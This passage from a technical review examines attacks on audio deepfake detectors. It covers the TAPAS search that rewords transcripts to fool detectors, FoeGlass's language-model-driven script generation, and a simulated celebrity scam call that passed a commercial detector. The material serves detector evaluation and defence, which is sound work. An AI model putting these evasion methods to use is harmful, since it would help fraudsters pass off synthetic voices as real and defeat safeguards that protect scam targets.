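A developer or assessor who has the detector's parameters can test directly how well it withstands white-box attacks. The test should use a many-step attack such as PGD, because one-step attacks have made weak detectors look strong, and it should include random noise of the same size as a control. Running the same perturbed audio through a second detector, fine-tuned from the same base model on different recordings, would show how much protection an operator gains by keeping the fine-tuned parameters secret.

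## Testing with reworded transcripts

Whoever makes a fake recording usually chooses its words. Rewording the transcript before synthesis has made conventional detectors, a commercial service and audio language models give wrong verdicts in many cases where they had been right. Most of the evidence comes from TAPAS, the automatic search by Nguyen and colleagues, and from the *SARA* study, which applied that search to five audio language models. *Turing's Echo* (Nguyen and Le, 2025) used a game to explore how word choice, grammar and sentence structure affect detection.

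### How words affect a detector that receives only sound

A conventional detector receives only the audio, but rewording the transcript changes that audio because the synthesiser generates it from the text. If "assistance" replaces "help", one syllable becomes three, so the recording gets longer and the stress falls in a different place. The "s" sounds in "assistance" also add energy at high frequencies. Neighbouring words may also sound different, because many synthesisers set pitch and timing across the whole sentence.

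These differences matter if the traces of synthesis are stronger in some sounds than in others. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) analysed one detector's decisions on the ASVspoof 5 dataset and found patterns across vowels, hissing consonants, voicing and pauses. The patterns varied with the speaker and the method of synthesis. Replacing a word could therefore remove the sounds that revealed the speech as synthetic.

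An audio language model could also respond to the words themselves, if it associates certain wording with real or fake speech.

### How TAPAS searches for words

Let T be the original transcript, G the synthesiser and F the detector, so that F(G(T)) is the verdict on the synthesised speech. TAPAS looks for a new transcript T̃ that

minimises distance(T, T̃), with SIM(T, T̃) = 1 and F(G(T̃)) = "real".

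SIM equals 1 only if the new transcript passes two checks. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the two transcripts must have similar meanings:

cos(e(T), e(T̃)) ≥ δ.

The Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network, converts the transcript T into e(T), a vector that represents its meaning. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and δ is the lowest cosine the tester accepts. This check is fairly weak on short sentences, because the vectors can stay similar when a single word changes an important fact.

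The search has three steps:

1. Remove each word in turn, synthesise what remains and record the detector's probability that the speech is real. The words whose removal raises this probability most come first in the ranking.
2. Try several substitutes for the top-ranked word, synthesising the whole sentence each time. Keep the substitute that raises the probability most, provided that it passes both checks.
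3. Move to the next word in the ranking, keeping the changes made so far.

The transcripts average about 11 words, so ranking the words uses about 11 of the roughly 60 queries per recording, and the rest test substitutes. The search never revisits a word, so it can miss combinations that would have worked. An attacker with more time could therefore exceed the published success rates.

### Three conventional detectors

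The TAPAS team tested three conventional detectors on 1,439 transcripts. They used nine synthetic voices from three synthesisers and four ways of choosing substitutes, which makes 108 experiments (3 × 9 × 4). All the recordings were fakes. These are the averages over voices and methods:

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST-2 | 92.8% | 41.3% | 56.1% |
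| CLAD | 95.7% | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| RawNet-2 | 96.7% | 79.6% | 18.8% |

CLAD's training on altered sound protected it well against noise, echo and fading, but evidently much less against reworded transcripts. Success rates also varied between voices, from 0% to over 90% for CLAD alone.

Methods that changed the meaning more tended to succeed more often. Against AASIST-2, replacing words with dictionary synonyms succeeded 41% of the time on average, with a meaning similarity of 93.5%. TextFooler, which picks words that appear in similar contexts, succeeded 69% of the time with a similarity of 88.6%. Looser paraphrasing probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since a third method succeeded 61% of the time with a similarity of 92.7%.

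In the control experiment, swapping in one random synonym, with no search for an effective one, made AASIST-2 misclassify up to 5.7% of recordings. One such swap raised the probability of "real" from 3.6% to 80.5%.

Before the attack, the team adjusted each detector to each voice, which helps explain the high clean accuracies. Using a small separate set of recordings, they recalculated the averages and spreads that the detector uses to scale its internal features. They aimed to catch more than 90% of the voice's fakes, but they do not report how the adjustment affected results on real speech.

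Another result suggests that the adjusted detector may have rejected much of the real speech. AASIST-2 had an equal error rate of 32.7% in separating real speech from unaltered fakes made with the Kokoro synthesiser. If that figure comes from the adjusted detector, any threshold that catches 90% of the fakes must reject at least 32.7% of the real speech. Rewording raised the equal error rate by about 10 points, to 42.9%, but lowered accuracy on Kokoro fakes by 57 points. The detector was already poor at separating these fakes from real speech, so a modest shift in its scores was enough to move many of them across the threshold.

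### A commercial detector

Against the commercial detector API-A, the team used TextFooler and, for each of four synthesisers, the voice that the detector had recognised best.

| Synthesiser | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coqui | 100% | 98% | 2.0% |
| Kokoro | 100% | 74% | 26.0% |
| F5 | 99% | 70% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 95% | 32% | 66.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that a commercial detector fell from 100% to 32%, but in the detailed results it started at 95% for OpenAI speech. The abstract may have combined figures for two synthesisers. CLAD did even worse on OpenAI speech, falling from 86% to 4%, while API-B, which labels most speech fake, barely changed.

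The team simulated a scam call based on a real fraud that used the actor Brad Pitt's identity. API-A initially gave each of the scammer's five lines less than a 1% chance of being real. After rewording, it gave them between 58.2% and 90.3%. Five successes out of five is surprising, because the voice came from F5 and the attack had succeeded on only 29.3% of F5 recordings in the main test. This may be because the lines appear to be longer than the test transcripts, which gives the search more words to change, or because the team picked an example that worked well.

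### What predicted resistance

To find out what made a detector resist rewording, the TAPAS study fitted a logistic regression to the reworded recordings from all 108 experiments. The regression estimated how the chance of a "real" verdict changed with each of 14 features when the others stayed the same.

The best predictor of resistance was how similar a voice's recordings looked inside the detector. The detector turns each recording i into a list of features, eᵢ. The team averaged these lists over the voice's N unaltered recordings to get a centre, c, and then calculated

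encoder similarity = (1/N) × Σ cos(eᵢ, c).

A similarity near 1 means that the detector represents the voice almost identically whatever words are spoken, so rewording is unlikely to move the recording across the boundary between fake and real. In the regression, higher similarity was associated with far fewer "real" verdicts (coefficient −0.90, standard error 0.011), and attacks rarely succeeded when similarity was close to 1.

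An evaluator can calculate this number before running any attack, so it is attractive as a quick check. But the standard error makes the result look more certain than it is, because each pair of detector and voice has only one similarity value. Three detectors and nine voices give only 27 values, however many recordings enter the regression. A useless detector that represented all speech alike, including real speech, would also get a high value.

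The coefficients for the detectors' F1 scores were even larger, at 3.13 for fakes and −2.59 for real speech. But with only three detectors, these scores mostly identify which detector produced the verdict.

Several other features are relevant to how the attack works:

| Change from the original to the reworded recording | Coefficient for a "real" verdict |
|---|---|
| Greater difference between the two spectrograms | +0.21 |
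| Less predictable wording | +0.08 |
| Longer duration | +0.07 |
| Harder to read | +0.04 |
| Less predictable sequence of speech sounds | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Larger share of words replaced | −0.35 |

In the last row, more replacements went with fewer "real" verdicts, probably because the search makes many replacements only when the first few have failed. A high number of changed words would then indicate a transcript that was hard to attack.

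A classifier that used these features predicted attack outcomes with an F1 score of 76.5%. The team warns that attackers could use such a classifier to choose promising words without querying the real detector, but they did not test this attack.

### Five audio language models

In *SARA*, Nguyen and colleagues used TAPAS with TextFooler and four Kokoro voices. The table gives each figure for direct mode, then for reasoning mode. Accuracy under attack was calculated from the published results for each voice, with all four weighted equally.

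| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 96.6% / 91.8% | 31.1% / 52.6% | 68% / 46% |
| gemma-3n | 72.6% / 76.4% | 54.9% / 82.8% | 44% / 15% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 67.4% / 98.6% | 82.8% / 31.5% | 16% / 68% |
| granite-speech | 35.8% / 83.6% | 94.3% / 51.8% | 4% / 47% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 35.6% / 81.2% | 95.6% / 90.0% | 4% / 9% |

After the attack, Qwen2-Audio and granite-speech gave many more correct verdicts in reasoning mode than without it, while Phi-4-multimodal and gemma-3n gave many fewer. Audio-Flamingo-3 failed in both modes. The paper states at one point that reasoning mode had the higher average success rate, but its reported averages show the reverse. Results vary so much across the five models that neither average is a good guide to how a sixth would behave.

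A model's response to altered sound also does not predict its response to altered words. Reasoning made Qwen2-Audio more vulnerable to noise, timing changes and echo, but it reduced the success rate of rewording attacks from 82.8% to 31.5%. The published figures for one of the four voices are identical with and without reasoning, which may be a copying error, but the model improved by a large margin on each of the other three.

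In direct mode, granite-speech and Audio-Flamingo-3 missed nearly two thirds of the unaltered Kokoro fakes, so a fraudster could often succeed without rewording the transcript. With the same synthesiser, voices and substitution method, TAPAS reports attack success rates of 82% against AASIST-2, 64% against CLAD and 36% against RawNet-2. Success rates against the audio language models cover a similar range. The two sets of results are not fully comparable, however, because Nguyen and colleagues do not describe adjusting their models to each voice, as TAPAS did with the conventional detectors.

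Qwen2-Audio in reasoning mode looks like the best choice from this table, but the test contained only fakes, so some of its apparent resistance may come from the bias towards "fake" that it seemed to show on In-the-Wild. Testing it on a matching set of real recordings would show whether this is the case. Several rates also changed considerably when the training explanations were written by a different model.

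### Letting a language model write the script

TAPAS starts with a sentence and tries to preserve it. An attacker who cares less about the exact message can let a language model write new sentences until the detector accepts them. *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach. Some of the team work at Reality Defender, which makes deepfake detectors.

For a text u, they define the detector's expected score as

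F(u) = E[f(G(u))],

where f is the detector's probability of "real" and the average covers the random variation in the synthesiser G. The aim is to find many different texts whose expected score is above the detector's threshold. In practice, FoeGlass synthesises each text once, so some successes may owe as much to a lucky version of the audio as to the words.

After each attempt, the language model receives the detector's score and a diversity score, along with its earlier successes, recent failures and the reasoning behind them. The diversity score is one minus the new recording's similarity to the most similar earlier recording. If it is too low, the system prompts the language model for a different text. Without this check, the language model might find one sentence that works and keep producing small variations of it.

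Dehdashtian and colleagues tested eight conventional detectors with three synthesisers. They generated 500 recordings for each combination and repeated the process five times. As a baseline, the same language model wrote texts without feedback. The table gives the average share of fakes that the eight detectors labelled real.

| Synthesiser | No feedback | With feedback | With feedback and three starting examples |
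|---|---|---|---|
| VITS | 33.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| Kokoro | 56.8% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| xTTS-v2 | 25.0% | 61.5% | 75.2% |

These figures are shares of all attempts, including the early failures, so an attacker who needs only one usable recording has better odds than the figures in the table. They are not attack success rates, because there is no original recording for comparison.

Some results were far from the average. For one detector, the share of missed xTTS-v2 fakes rose from 2.2% to 96.3%. Another detector was affected far more by the synthesiser than by the wording. It missed only about 4% of xTTS-v2 fakes with or without guidance, but it missed 95.6% of Kokoro fakes before any attack.

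Feedback may not account for all the gains. The baseline instructions were to write natural-sounding text, while the FoeGlass instructions were to write text that would deceive a detector by imitating human speech. A fairer baseline would use the same instructions and omit only the scores.

Training on a synthesiser's output did not guarantee that a detector would catch new recordings from it. One detector missed 0.35% of the VITS recordings in ASVspoof 5, which was part of its training data. It missed 16.9% of new VITS recordings made from unguided texts and 81.3% of those from FoeGlass. The increase to 16.9% occurred without an attack, though the new recordings may have differed in voice or settings as well as text.

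Fakes made for one detector usually fooled the others more often than unguided fakes did, so an attacker may not need access to the target detector. Larger detectors were also vulnerable. The share of Kokoro fakes that passed a detector with about a billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 27.2%. The paper labels these figures "accuracy", but its text describes them as attack success rates, the only reading that fits. Dehdashtian and colleagues did not test commercial detectors or audio language models.

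### What is said and how it sounds

Audio language models tend to follow the words of a recording when the sound contradicts them. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on emotion in speech. The models tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral, and failed to identify the emotion when voice and words disagreed.

In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to background sounds and to the speaker's age and gender. They made more than 2,700 clips, such as cheerful words in a sad voice, talk about a kitchen over traffic noise, or a young voice describing retirement, and asked seven models open questions about the sound. The table gives accuracy for four of the models when words and sound conflicted and the question contained no misleading hint.

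| Model | Emotion | Background sound | Speaker's age or gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1% | 2.9% | 32.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 7.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0% | 14.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Random guessing among the four emotions would have scored 25%, so the models were relying on the words, not just failing to detect the tone. Adding a false description of the voice to the question lowered accuracy further, and no model exceeded 3.4% on emotion. GPT-4o-Audio was right 93.6% of the time when the question stated the correct emotion and 0.1% when the words and the question both indicated a wrong one.

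Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the sound but do not act on it, citing high "sensitivity" scores such as 79.3% for Qwen2-Audio on emotion. The score measures how often a model's answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between a clip whose tone matches its words and one whose tone does not. High sensitivity does not prove that a model perceived the sound, because a model that ignored the sound and always followed the words would get a perfect score by being right on the first clip and wrong on the second.

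*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) provides better support for the same conclusion. It found that information about the sound could still be recovered from the language model's last layer, but the model failed to connect it to the correct answer. If so, training might teach a model to use what it already represents. The models in *DEAF* had no special training for the questions, whereas those in *SARA* had been trained to tell real speech from fake. The figures above may therefore exaggerate how much a trained detector depends on words.

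### Word content or acoustic change?

Rewording could fool detectors either because they have learned which words tend to appear in fakes or because the new words produce sounds they handle badly. Removing the influence of wording would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

Training data gives some support to the first explanation. In ASVspoof 2019, the transcripts of the fakes are longer and less predictable than those of the real recordings. Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, found a similar problem in ASVspoof 5. They sorted its training recordings into 32 groups by what the speakers said. Most groups contained only fakes, and the real recordings were concentrated in a few. A detector could therefore learn to recognise sentences instead of traces of synthesis.

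Dao and colleagues then trained a conventional detector to discard information about wording. They trained one branch of the network to identify what the speaker had said, and trained the shared encoder to make that branch fail. Over nine other datasets, the pooled equal error rate fell from 13.67% to 9.56% with this adversarial training alone, and to 8.72% when the team also limited how much information the branch could remove. The original detector had evidently relied on wording as a shortcut, which hurt its accuracy on these datasets. However, the team did not measure resistance to reworded transcripts.

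If audio language models rely too much on meaning, as Guo and colleagues argue, they might be especially prone to such shortcuts. But that alone doesn't explain why TAPAS works, because its search tries to keep the meaning the same. A model that used only meaning should classify the speech the same way before and after the rewording. For the classification to change, it would have to depend on the particular words or the style of the sentence.

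The TAPAS regression also contradicts the simplest version of the shortcut theory, in which detectors learned from ASVspoof 2019 that unpredictable wording suggests a fake. If that were true, unusual synonyms should make speech look more fake, but the regression showed the opposite. Detectors retrained on balanced transcripts remained vulnerable, though detectors may still learn subtler associations with particular words.

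The topic of the speech seems not to affect at least one conventional detector. Müller and colleagues found that DETECT-3B-Omni caught 99.6% of fakes with harmless sentences and 99.5% of fakes with fraudulent ones. These are averages over hundreds of sentences, so the detector could still do badly on a few.

The acoustic explanation fits the TAPAS results better. Detectors labeled speech "real" more often when the spectrogram changed more, and they were harder to fool when their representation of a voice barely changed from one sentence to another. The differences between voices also support this explanation. RawNet-2 never failed with one Kokoro voice and failed most of the time with another, although the search began with the same transcripts. A detector that relied mainly on words should have performed more similarly on the two voices.

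This makes acoustic change the more likely cause for conventional detectors. For audio language models the question is open, because *SARA* did not separate the effect of acoustic change from that of word content. One test would be to have other voices read the reworded transcripts that succeeded with one synthetic voice. If the same words fooled the model in every voice, word content would be the more likely cause. People could also record the original and reworded transcripts. Any consistent shift in the model's verdicts on those recordings could not come from a synthesiser's artefacts.

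## Comparing model families and voices

The voice used to read a reworded script heavily affects whether a detector recognises the speech as fake. In reasoning mode, Phi-4-multimodal still detected about 79% of the fakes in one synthetic voice after a rewording attack, but only about 4% in another. A fair comparison therefore needs the same voices for every model. In *SARA*, Nguyen and colleagues attacked all five audio language models with the same four voice profiles from the Kokoro synthesiser.

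### Accuracy under attack for each voice

The published results give a clean accuracy and an attack success rate for each pair of model and voice. Together they give accuracy under attack. For Qwen2-Audio and the British male voice, clean accuracy was 98.8% and the attack success rate was 19.5%, so

accuracy under attack = 98.8% × (1 − 0.195) = 79.5%.

The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack for every pair in reasoning mode.

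| Model | American female | American male | British female | British male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.3% / 72% | 98.9% / 47% | 98.4% / 71% | 98.8% / 80% |
| granite-speech | 97.4% / 58% | 40.5% / 1% | 98.4% / 64% | 98.2% / 64% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 72.8% / 4% | 95.5% / 42% | 99.4% / 60% | 99.5% / 79% |
| gemma-3n | 54.4% / 0% | 86.0% / 22% | 75.8% / 8% | 89.4% / 30% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 65.1% / 1% | 92.1% / 17% | 77.0% / 3% | 90.6% / 14% |

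After rewording, granite-speech still detected between 58% and 64% of the fakes with three of the voices, but only about 1% with the American male voice. The attack success rate for that voice was 97.0%, but the model had already missed 59.5% of the fakes before rewording. The choice of test voices can therefore determine whether granite-speech appears useless or fairly robust.

Four of the five models each caught at most 4% of the fakes in the voice that model handled worst. Qwen2-Audio's worst voice was the American male one, for which it caught 47% of the fakes.

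That 47% may be wrong, however, because it comes from the American male voice, whose published figures are identical in direct and reasoning mode. For each of Qwen2-Audio's other voices, the success rates in the two modes differ by more than 60 points. Without the American male voice, the model's average attack success rate would fall from 31.5% to 24.6% in reasoning mode and rise from 82.8% to 93.0% in direct mode.

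### The same voices in direct mode

| Model | American female | American male | British female | British male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.9% / 0.5% | 98.9% / 47% | 39.2% / 0.6% | 86.8% / 16% |
| granite-speech | 0.5% / 0% | 12.7% / 0.1% | 55.7% / 3% | 74.3% / 12% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 88.3% / 27% | 98.1% / 67% | 100% / 94% | 99.9% / 82% |
| gemma-3n | 3.1% / 0% | 93.1% / 42% | 94.7% / 36% | 99.4% / 97% |
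| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0% / 0% | 46.9% / 1% | 4.0% / 0% | 91.3% / 14% |

With the British female voice, Phi-4-multimodal detected about 94% of the reworded fakes in direct mode and 60% in reasoning mode. Its clean accuracy was almost the same in both modes, so nearly all of the difference comes from the attack. Gemma-3n fell further with the British male voice, from 97% to 30%.

The effect of reasoning mode on each model was consistent across voices. It lowered Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy under attack for all four voices and raised granite-speech's for all four. It did not raise gemma-3n's accuracy for any voice, nor did it lower that of Qwen2-Audio or Audio-Flamingo-3. Reasoning therefore seems to affect the trained models differently, but each one comes from a single training run, which may not be typical of its family.

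### Which model comes first?

The ranking depends on the attack as well as the mode. This table gives average accuracy under attack. For rewording, the average is over the four voices. For signal-level attacks, it is over the three recipes (noise, timing, and volume with fades and echo).

| Model | Rewording, direct | Rewording, reasoning | Signal-level, direct | Signal-level, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
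| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 4% | 9% | 70% | 52% |
| gemma-3n | 44% | 15% | 69% | 39% |
| granite-speech | 4% | 47% | 66% | 41% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16% | 68% | 63% | 53% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68% | 46% | 56% | 48% |

In direct mode, Phi-4-multimodal did best against rewording and worst against signal-level perturbations. Audio-Flamingo-3 did best against signal-level perturbations but caught hardly any reworded fakes. In reasoning mode, Qwen2-Audio did best against both, although it led Audio-Flamingo-3 by less than half a point on signal-level perturbations.

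The columns can be used to compare models but not types of attack, because only the signal-level test included real speech. A model that always answered "fake" would score 100% on the rewording test and probably about 50% on the signal-level test.

A buyer who expects both kinds of attack might judge each model by its weaker result. By that measure, Phi-4-multimodal in direct mode narrowly beats Qwen2-Audio in reasoning mode, 56% to 53%. But Qwen2-Audio is well ahead on the worst voice, 47% to 27%. Neither model is safe if an attacker can try several voices, and both did badly on recordings from outside the ASVspoof series.

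### Are female voices easier to pass off as real?

The TAPAS study by Nguyen and colleagues concluded that synthetic female voices were more likely to escape detection. The *SARA* results partly support this. In reasoning mode, ten pairs of female and male voices had the same model and accent. The attack success rate was higher for the female voice in seven pairs, lower in two and equal in one.

| Model | American female | American male | British female | British male |
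|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.3% | 52.1% | 28.1% | 19.5% |
| granite-speech | 40.7% | 97.0% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94.7% | 55.8% | 39.5% | 20.5% |
| gemma-3n | 100% | 74.9% | 89.1% | 67.0% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 98.1% | 81.4% | 96.0% | 84.5% |
| Average | 72.0% | 72.2% | 57.5% | 45.2% |

This is weak evidence. If gender made no difference and the nine untied pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. But the pairs are not independent, because all five models were tested on the same two female and two male voices. Averaged over the models, the American female and male voices were equally effective. One of the two exceptions, Qwen2-Audio's American pair, includes the suspicious figures.

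The same table supports a claim about accent at least as well. In eight of ten comparisons between voices of the same gender, the attack succeeded less often with the British voice than with the American one. The average success rate was 51% for the British voices and 72% for the American ones.

In direct mode the gender pattern looks stronger, with a higher published success rate for the female voice in nine of ten pairs. Several of those rates are not very informative, because the models caught almost none of the unaltered fakes in the American female voice. Accuracy under attack does not have this problem. It was also lower for the female voice in every pair except Phi-4-multimodal with the British voices, so a fraudster would have had more success with the female voices in this test.

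TAPAS tested conventional detectors with Kokoro voices, cloned voices of four famous people, and one other male voice. The table gives attack success rates averaged over TAPAS's four ways of choosing substitute words.

| Voice | AASIST-2 | CLAD | RawNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro, American female | 64.6% | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Kokoro, American male | 58.0% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| Kokoro, British female | 67.1% | 36.2% | 38.4% |
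| Kokoro, British male | 58.1% | 54.7% | 1.1% |
| Coqui, Taylor Swift | 82.0% | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| Coqui, Oprah Winfrey | 20.1% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Coqui, Donald Trump | 69.9% | 37.3% | 11.4% |
| Coqui, Elon Musk | 22.5% | 36.9% | 0.1% |
| F5, male | 62.2% | 91.6% | 21.5% |

The female Kokoro voice had the higher rate in five of six comparisons. The exception was CLAD with the British voices, where the male voice's rate was 18.5 points higher.

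Among the cloned voices, gender was a poor predictor of attack success. Against AASIST-2, the attack succeeded 82.0% of the time with Swift's voice and 20.1% with Winfrey's. The success rates for the two men differed by 47 points, while the women's average was only about five points higher than the men's. CLAD's weakest result came from F5's male voice.

### How many voices stand behind a label?

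"American female" in these tests seems to mean one synthetic voice. *SARA* and TAPAS do not name the Kokoro voices they used or explain the choice. *Voices*, the list that accompanies the Kokoro synthesiser, contains 11 American female, 9 American male, 4 British female and 4 British male voices.

These voices also differ in the quality and amount of their training data, which the list grades. The best American female voice has an A and the best American male voice a C+. The best British female voice has a B− and the best British male voice a C. If the researchers picked the highest-graded voice for each label, both female voices had better training data than the male voices they were compared with. Better data could make a voice more natural and harder to detect, which would look like an effect of gender. Length may also matter, because most Kokoro voices work best on passages of 100 to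 200 tokens, much longer than the test sentences, and some may perform better on short sentences than others.

A stronger test would use all 28 English voices with the same transcripts and treat each voice, rather than each recording, as one observation. These 15 female and 13 male voices all come from one synthesiser, so adding clones of many real speakers would show whether the pattern extends beyond it.

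### Conflicting results on gender

Larger tests of conventional detectors, without rewording attacks, differ on which gender has the higher error rate. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 with five trained on CodecFake, a collection of fakes from neural codecs. All five in the ASVspoof group had higher equal error rates on female speech, while all five in the CodecFake group had higher rates on male speech. For one design, the rates were 25.7% on female speech and 18.3% on male speech after training on ASVspoof 2019, but 14.2% and 16.2% after training on CodecFake.

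El Kheir and colleagues attribute the reversal to imbalanced training data, since about 81% of the recordings in CodecFake have female voices. But ASVspoof 2019 also has more female than male training speakers, 12 to 8 (Dar and Ross, 2026, *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*). If detectors simply did better on the majority gender, those trained on either dataset should have done better on female voices. Something else about the datasets, such as their synthesisers, probably contributed.

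ASVspoof 2019 may therefore help explain the pattern in *SARA*, where all five models were trained on it. Its transcripts also differ in length by gender. In the training set, they average 9.1 tokens for fake female voices and 6.9 for real ones, compared with 7.9 and 7.1 for male voices. A detector trained on such data could learn different cues for female and male voices.

Balanced training data does not guarantee equal results. Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested five systems on ASVspoof 5, which has nearly equal numbers of male and female speakers. Three caught a larger share of fakes with female voices than with male voices, by 3 to 11 points, the opposite of what TAPAS would suggest. AASIST, one of the five, wrongly flagged 35.8% of real male speech and 27.9% of real female speech.

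*Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026), a later paper on the same dataset, also reports a 7.8-point gap for AASIST, but with women's real speech flagged more often. Both papers define the measure the same way, so one may have a reversed sign, and neither direction is reliable until the team explains the difference. The later paper also reports higher equal error rates for women with both detectors it tested, while *SCDF* (2025), which introduced a dataset for studying bias, found lower error rates for women.

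A general rule about female voices is therefore unlikely. The evidence from *SARA* and TAPAS still suggests that a detector can be much weaker for some voices than others.

### When a detector learns the speaker

A detector may classify speech by who seems to be speaking instead of by traces of synthesis. Dar and Ross argue that standard training data encourages this because real recordings come from people and fakes from machines, so some vocal characteristics occur more often with one label. The detector could learn to associate those characteristics with that label, which would work on familiar speakers but fail on new ones.

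The shortcut is probably weaker in ASVspoof 2019 than this account suggests. The systems that made its fakes learned from the real speakers in the collection, so similar voices appear under both labels. A detector could still learn the small differences between a speaker and an imperfect imitation.

Dar and Ross propose an Identity Sensitivity Score for individual recordings. It starts with the detector's probability p that recording A is fake, expressed as log-odds:

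ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)).

A separate speaker-recognition model measures how similar the voice in A is to each of ten other speakers, S₁ to S₁₀. For each speaker, the method adds a multiple of this similarity to the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

pᵢ = σ(ℓ + α × cos(A, Sᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Dar and Ross set α to 5. The Identity Sensitivity Score is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the ten probabilities. A high score is supposed to mean that the verdict depends on the speaker.

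Two conventional detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, were tested on ASVspoof 2019. AASIST's median score was 29 times higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones, and a randomly chosen error had a higher score than a randomly chosen correct verdict 95.4% of the time. RawNet2's median score was 52 times higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones.

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of speaker identity than they appear, because the method never gives the detector a different voice. It adds a number from another model to the detector's output, so two detectors that give a recording the same probability also get the same Identity Sensitivity Score, even if only one relies on the speaker.

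The score also depends strongly on how confident the detector was. Suppose the middle half of the similarities covers a range of 0.1, which becomes 0.5 after multiplying by α. The adjusted probabilities then spread over about 0.12 if they centre on 0.5, but only about 0.005 if they centre on 0.99. This 25-fold difference requires no change in the voice and is nearly as large as the 29-fold difference for AASIST. Ranking verdicts by lack of confidence alone predicted AASIST's errors almost as well as the score did (93.6% compared with 95.4%).

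To try to rule out this explanation, Dar and Ross took 500 real recordings that each detector had judged correctly, half with high Identity Sensitivity Scores and half with low ones, and converted them to other speakers' voices. AASIST's probability of "fake" changed by 0.107 on average in the high group and 0.006 in the low group, a 19-fold difference. For RawNet2 the difference was about 31-fold.

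This experiment measures the detector's response to new audio, but it does not isolate the effect of the speaker, because voice conversion also adds traces of synthesis. Any alteration tends to move an uncertain probability more than a confident one. A better control would convert each recording into its own speaker's voice and match the two groups by initial confidence. The converted recordings were all fakes, so a good detector should have sharply raised its estimated probability that each was fake. The tiny change in the low group suggests that AASIST still classified most of those recordings as real. Dar and Ross describe their results as consistent with reliance on identity, not proof of it.

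Other studies give mixed support. *SNAP* (2026) found that speaker identity dominates the features produced by encoders such as WavLM, and that detectors built on them often overfit to the speakers in their training data. *SpeechFake* (2025) tested a detector on fakes from a single synthesiser that can imitate many speakers. The equal error rate was 0.01% in the easiest setting, with familiar speakers, and 0.64% when the fake speakers were new. Speaker familiarity therefore had some effect, but the detector clearly did not rely only on recognising voices. The effect might be larger with new synthesisers.

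No one appears to have applied the Identity Sensitivity Score to an audio language model. Some of the direct-mode results in *SARA* are consistent with a speaker shortcut. Granite-speech caught 0.5% of the unaltered fakes in one voice from the Kokoro synthesiser and 74.3% in another. Differences in the quality of the voices could also explain this gap, so the shortcut remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require real and synthetic speech from the same people, including some the model had never heard.

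### Training on another model's explanations

If a model's family determined its resistance, the results should stay roughly the same after retraining on similar data. Nguyen and colleagues provide a partial check. They trained and attacked four of the models again in reasoning mode, using the second training set, with explanations from Audio-Flamingo-3 instead of Qwen2-Audio. These are the attack success rates:

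| Model | Rewording, main set | Rewording, second set | Signal-level, main set | Signal-level, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 31.5% | 3.9% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| granite-speech | 51.8% | 16.3% | 49.7% | 48.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 52.6% | 11.7% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| gemma-3n | 82.8% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 85.7% |
| Average | 54.7% | 31.3% | 47.7% | 57.5% |

One of the study's main findings is that rewording succeeds more often than signal-level perturbations. With the main training set, this did not hold for Qwen2-Audio, and the differences for granite-speech and Phi-4-multimodal were small. With the second set, signal-level perturbations succeeded more often against these four models, except for gemma-3n, which was still more vulnerable to rewording.

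Gemma-3n's second training run seems to have gone wrong. Its accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 was 52.9%, far below the 89.7% it would have scored by always answering "fake". The change is clearer in the other three models, where the average success rate of rewording fell from 45% to 11%, while the rate for signal-level perturbations rose only from 47% to 48%.

The improvement could come from a stronger tendency to answer "fake", since the rewording test had no real speech. The clean results show little sign of this. If half the recordings in the signal-level test were real, granite-speech recognised about 85% of real speech after training on the second set, compared with about 68% after training on the main one. However, these estimates come from ASVspoof recordings, so they do not rule out a tendency to call Kokoro's voices fake.

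Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning patterns they found do not depend on which model generated the training explanations. That conclusion does not extend to the success rates of rewording attacks, which changed too much. Phi-4-multimodal's rate fell by 41 points with no change of model family, a larger difference than most of the gaps between models in the main results.

Some differences between the models persisted. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate for rewording with both training sets, and gemma-3n had the highest. Qwen2-Audio might have had an advantage with the main set because the text was in its own style, but it also had the lowest rate when trained on explanations from Audio-Flamingo-3. This is modest evidence that something about the model itself matters, though model families differ in several ways at once, including the encoder, the language model and the data that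 each developer used.

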